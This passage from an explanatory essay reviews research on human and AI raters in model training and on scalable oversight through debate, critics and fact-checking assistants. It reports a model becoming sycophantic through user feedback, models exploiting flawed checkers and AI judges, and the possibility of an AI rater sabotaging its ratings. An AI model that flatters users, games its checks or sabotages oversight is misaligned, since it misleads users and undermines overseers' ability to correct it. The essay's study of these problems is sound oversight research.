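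OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users also seemed to like the model in a trial. But such trials measure things like thumbs-up clicks and which of two answers people prefer, so flattery was likely to score well in them, as it had in training. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

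The case fits the way shared errors add up. Users didn't have to rate carelessly, because training could amplify even a slight preference for agreeable answers if many of them shared it. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so user feedback may not have been the main cause.

User feedback also differs from paid rating because users choose which answers to rate and usually rate only one at a time. They also judge replies to their own messages, which gives them a personal reason to prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's misconceptions. A paid rater judging a stranger's conversation lacks that personal motive but may have others, such as meeting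 a deadline. The episode is therefore good evidence about what training can do with a shared bias, but almost none about how hard paid raters try.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

Companies now do a good deal of training without asking raters which answer is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's final answer against a known solution or runs its code against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models rely on this approach. AI judges rate answers to many tasks that a program can't check. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that two widely used collections of preference data, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, got their labels from models roughly in GPT-4's class, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 got theirs from people.

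Automated checking removes disengaged raters from much of the process. A program that runs tests checks the thousandth answer exactly as it checked the first. But it also repeats the same mistakes, and training amplifies errors of that kind. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of correct answers that were written differently from the reference answer. Rejecting correct answers mostly slows a model's learning, but accepting wrong ones is more dangerous. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a well-known coding benchmark, an attacker found an incorrect solution that passed all the tests. One AI judge wrongly accepted standard opening phrases, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained on its verdicts ended up being "Thought Process:".

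AI judges can also inherit human biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, a Google model, chose between responses using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still rewarded sycophancy. Ordinary bugs can do as much harm. Wu notes that UltraFeedback contained a scoring error, and that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the error only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release.

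### Where human labels still matter

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used people and AI judges together to build a dataset of 26 million preference pairs. For mathematics and code, the researchers found LLMs "more efficient and reliable than human annotators", partly because few annotators are experts in every kind of problem. For pairs that needed specialist knowledge, they considered LLMs with tools the only practical alternative to paying experts.

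Their results for preference data in general were more mixed. When AI judges filtered a batch of pairs without human guidance, the resulting reward model improved by only 0.1 points on average across several benchmarks, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. AI judges working alone agreed with the team's verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools. AI judges given similar pairs that people had already labeled did best, at 93% and 84%.

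The verified labels came from people who were allowed to use AI tools, so the comparison may favor methods that combine people and AI. The objective pairs included a lot of fact-finding as well as mathematics and code, so the 75% doesn't contradict the team's view of LLMs on those last two subjects. The judges in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. The three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 would probably do much better on questions with a definite answer, but they averaged 71% on a second dataset, about safety, compared with 92% on RewardBench.

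The human work was valuable mainly because of how the team organized it. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good response should contain, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Annotators had to look facts up, weren't allowed to rely entirely on an LLM, and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better. Raters who have a few minutes, no tools and no way to skip are closer to the first group, so even if their labels are nearly useless, that doesn't show that people have nothing to add.

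People must also define what an automatic judge should look for. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which a strong AI judge scored answers against a written list of criteria. Judges who didn't use the list preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of prompts. The AI judge couldn't make up for a poor list, so somebody has to notice when results seem wrong despite good scores, as OpenAI's expert testers did.

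Small sets of trusted labels can also keep self-labeling from failing. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labeling 20% of the problems prevented a model from collapsing if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. Human effort is probably most useful on items where AI judges are likely to make the same mistake.

As companies use fewer human labels, each label has more influence. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or one for every 260 pairs in the finished dataset. If those annotators had all favored polished answers too much, the AI judges that learned from their examples could have spread that bias through millions of pairs.

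## Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI

When raters can't judge a model's outputs alone, a company can give them an AI assistant that looks up facts, points out flaws or argues against the model. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between an AI and its overseer widens, so they plan to use AI for part of the oversight of very capable systems.

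The approach fails if the rater just follows the assistant, because the rater will then miss every fault that the assistant misses, and those may be the faults that matter most. An assistant that resembles the model under review is likely to miss the same faults as that model. Shah and colleagues worry about models whose confident answers pass human review even though the model has information showing they are wrong.

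### Giving people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues tested two ways of combining people with an AI fact-checker. One was to divide the sentences to be checked between people and the AI, and the other was to show people the AI's work. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict with reasons. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict among the usable runs, and used the share of those runs that gave this verdict as a measure of the AI's confidence.

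Overall, the AI was more accurate (87.7%) than a majority vote of unaided raters (80.6%, though an appendix lists 84.7% for the same vote with no explanation of the difference). But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. Using people's majority verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

That is about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases. It might be even smaller on new sentences, since the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best on these sentences.

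### Nine kinds of help

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They compared ten groups of about 72 raters, one unaided and nine shown different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the unaided group and seven kinds of help. Its figures are approximate and derived from the paper's regression results.

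| Help shown | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no reliable change | no reliable change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict | higher | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | about 53% | no reliable change |
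| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 45% | no reliable change |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | no reliable change | no reliable change | 64.9% |

The three kinds of help that caused overreliance all combined a verdict with confidence or reasoning. Raters who saw the full output did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. The other two kinds, which left out the verdict, caused no reliable harm.

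Only the search results with selected evidence produced a statistically significant increase in overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Jain and colleagues think the evidence stayed useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But this was one of nine comparisons, which weakens the result. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low.

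Every kind of help increased the time raters spent on a sentence, so those who followed wrong verdicts don't seem to have been hurrying. They may still have done less checking of their own, because they spent some of the extra time reading the assistant's output. The opposing cases were twice as long as any other kind of help, and the researchers suspect that raters disengaged and ignored them. The time records don't support a complete loss of interest, but raters could have looked at the long text without taking much in.

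A bonus also slowed raters down. Jain and colleagues offered some groups double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9% without help, which could be chance, and it didn't rise at all with help. Raters spent more time without becoming much more accurate, which suggests they were near the limit of what they could judge. The target may also have seemed out of reach to people who were normally right about two-thirds of the time.

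The one exception was that the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Some of these raters may have been holding back on the hardest items. But the bonus did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict from following the AI when it was wrong.

### Help that stops helping

The project's best result, 91.3%, came from a further round in which 264 raters saw search results and evidence. The researchers again used people's majority verdict for the uncertain sentences and the AI's for the rest. They compare this with the 89.3% from unaided raters, but those raters were new to the project, while many of the aided raters may have had practice from earlier rounds.

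A later round gives a fairer comparison because all the groups came from the same, more experienced pool. Combining the AI with unaided raters gave 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for raters who saw evidence. Practice therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement that had seemed to come from the evidence.

By that round, unaided raters were individually right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer helped them reliably, and the full output with confidence lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was still right on only about 60% of those sentences, so better raters had more to lose by following it. Some of the raters' improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool, but either way, a company can't test an assistant once on newcomers and assume that it will keep helping.

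### When the team does worse than its better member

Improving on a strong AI is also difficult outside fact-checking. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

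On average, the combination of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure is an average of opposite effects. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing when to trust the AI. If so, people working with an AI are least likely to beat the AI alone when it is much better at the task than they are, which is when companies most need help.

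Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, but newer research has found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, and combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat such differences between groups of experiments as hypotheses to test, and they checked only small samples of what the agents extracted.

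Neither meta-analysis measures effort or deference. A team can perform worse than its AI alone because the person accepted bad advice or rejected good advice, and the two problems need opposite remedies.

### Convincing explanations of the wrong answer

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recorded how long people took and what happened when the AI was wrong. They gave 20 claims to each of 80 people on Prolific. Earlier crowdworkers had written the claims to fool fact-checkers. Some participants saw only the claim, others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others also saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false.

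| Help shown | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

ChatGPT's explanations saved time and did not appear to reduce accuracy on average, but people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so participants would have scored higher if they had always copied its answer.

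The shorter times don't prove laziness. Most people would need about eight minutes to read the nearly 1,900 words in ten passages, so the people who took two and a half minutes must also have skimmed. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which is better evidence of deference. When asked how they had decided, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

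Showing people explanations for both sides reduced overreliance, but they were no more accurate than people shown the Wikipedia passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Some people may sense that they are relying on the AI too much. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, also found that wrong AI labels misled crowdworkers, but the crowdworkers reported less confidence when they made these mistakes. A company that recorded raters' confidence could send low-confidence judgments to a second rater.

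### Critics and debates

An assistant can also look for faults instead of giving an overall verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than contractors from the group that worked on ChatGPT. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task and had experience with the programming language, but sometimes lacked other knowledge that the task required. The bugs they missed therefore look much more like a sign of inability than of lack of effort. According to Jain and colleagues, people helped by CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

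In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see.

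Hiding a text from judges is a convenient way to create a competence gap, but it makes the problem easier because a debater can settle a dispute by quoting the right line, which the judge will understand. A quotation is less useful to a rater who can read every line of a proof but can't follow the argument.

These experiments usually use a single adviser, or consultant, as the comparison. The researchers assign it to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) made this adviser stronger, judges agreed with it more often and so became less accurate. How often judges agree with an adviser is a direct but crude measure of deference.

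But a real AI is usually right far more than half the time. If it is right on 90% of questions, a judge who always defers to it scores 90%, so a debate is worth holding only if it raises the judge's score above that. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with any such method than when they simply saw a leading model's own answer.

### Twenty minutes of research

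Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of this more realistic case, in which the AI is usually right and people know it. In the first, 192 people on Prolific each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated which of two answers was right, questioned a chatbot and then estimated again. The chatbot's answer was right on three of the four questions.

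People were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by always adopting its answers. The probability they assigned to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81% on average, and it rose less when the chatbot was wrong, so people weren't following it blindly. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong. In 40 of those 72 cases, they had noticed it contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation.

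Participants who first read arguments for both answers did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but not reliably better overall. The median time per question was about seven minutes, and the researchers replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes. Low effort is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, but replacing the fastest participants also removed people who might have shown how common low effort is.

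In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks and were paid $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. Half also received questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into, though experts judged only about 40% of these useful.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The freelancers answered 73% correctly when they had the suggested questions and 74% when they didn't. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

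Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, with people becoming surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for one of its claims. These freelancers had time, a search engine and good pay, and most of them presumably tried. A rater can therefore make a real effort and still defer to the AI, because the effort goes into confirming what the AI has already told them.

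### Debates with strong beliefs

Two recent studies tested whether debate can change the minds of people who already hold beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a conversation with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and balanced the groups so that about half of each began with a false general belief.

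| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, people improved with debate but not with a single adviser. The improvement in the third row is less impressive because that group started below chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that the final accuracy of 57.6% is reliably better than chance or than the 48.8% reached with a single adviser.

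Rahman and colleagues provide the clearest measure of deference. In 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, judges kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of conversations with a single adviser. These judges spent about 11 minutes on each task and had to justify their decisions in writing, so presumably many of those who changed their minds did so after some thought.

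The main results from Carro and colleagues cover accuracy and confidence but not effort. Their best result came from weighting votes by the judges' confidence, which raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

Debate may also work less well against stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

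### What the remedies cost

A common way to reduce overreliance is to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this worked. But the judges in the experiments by Recchia, by Rahman and by Carro all gave a first judgment, and many still moved toward wrong advice. None of these experiments had a comparison group that skipped this step, so they can't show whether people would have deferred even more without it. Many of the first judgments were also little better than guesses, which are easy to abandon.

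A rater's first judgment also gives the company a label from before the AI could influence the rater. The company can then track deference by counting how many raters change their minds, but raters have to do much of the task twice.

Showing evidence without a verdict worked best for inexperienced raters in the fact-checking project, and Si and colleagues found that people overrelied on AI less when shown Wikipedia passages than when shown explanations. Judging from evidence takes longer, and raters need to know enough to draw their own conclusions. An AI that selects the quotations can also mislead raters by leaving some out, even if it gives no opinion.

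Routing by confidence saves the most labor, but it can leave many of the AI's mistakes unchecked. Based on the figures that Jain and colleagues report, their AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125, more than half, were among the sentences that no person would see, as were any mistakes that the AI made with complete confidence. A company could reduce this risk by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases. Only about one in 13 of these would contain a mistake, so the company would probably have to plant some known faults among them to keep raters alert.

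Raters can also abstain. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments in which people were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. At that rate, a company would pay for more than three judgments for each one it kept, and a quarter of the kept judgments would still be wrong. Permission to abstain differs slightly from this filter because raters could use it to skip tedious items as well as hard ones.

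Software can check some mathematics and code automatically. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program verifies every step, so the result doesn't depend on the rater's effort or knowledge of the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the company wanted to prove. That is usually a much shorter task than checking the proof, but it requires different expertise, and a rater might approve the statement without checking it because the proof passed. Most of what raters judge, such as legal advice or the tone of a reply, has no formal version to check.

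### An alarm or a judge

Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary even if AI raters become more accurate overall. People and AI have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to fool one may not fool the other. An AI rater might also sabotage its ratings. Someone also has to ask people what they value. An AI that could predict people's decisions perfectly might make asking unnecessary, but a company would need people's actual decisions to check the predictions.

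The opposing view is that people should stay out of decisions that an AI makes more reliably. The meta-analyses support this view, as does the finding that freelancers matched GPT-4 only after 20 minutes of research per question. Collins reached the same conclusion about recruiters. The experiment by Carro and colleagues also supports it, since five commercial AI models judged the same kinds of claims with 79% to 96% accuracy after a debate, compared with 57.6% for people. However, the researchers had deliberately recruited many people who began with false beliefs.

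Much of this disagreement disappears if the person's judgment is used to flag items for review instead of to make the final decision. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items and a rater who works independently is right on 70. If the rater has the final say, accuracy falls to 70%. But the two will disagree on about 34 items, including 7 of the AI's 10 mistakes. An expert who correctly settles those 34 items brings accuracy to 97%.

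When a rater defers to the AI, their disagreements no longer flag most of its mistakes. If the rater sees the AI's verdict and copies it on 80% of items, the two disagree on about 7 items, which include only one or two of the mistakes, and accuracy stays near 91%. In practice, people's errors also overlap with the AI's, so even an independent rater would catch somewhat fewer than 7 mistakes.

The expert also has to check more false alarms per caught mistake as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the rater is still right 70% of the time, there are about 42 false alarms for each mistake the rater catches.
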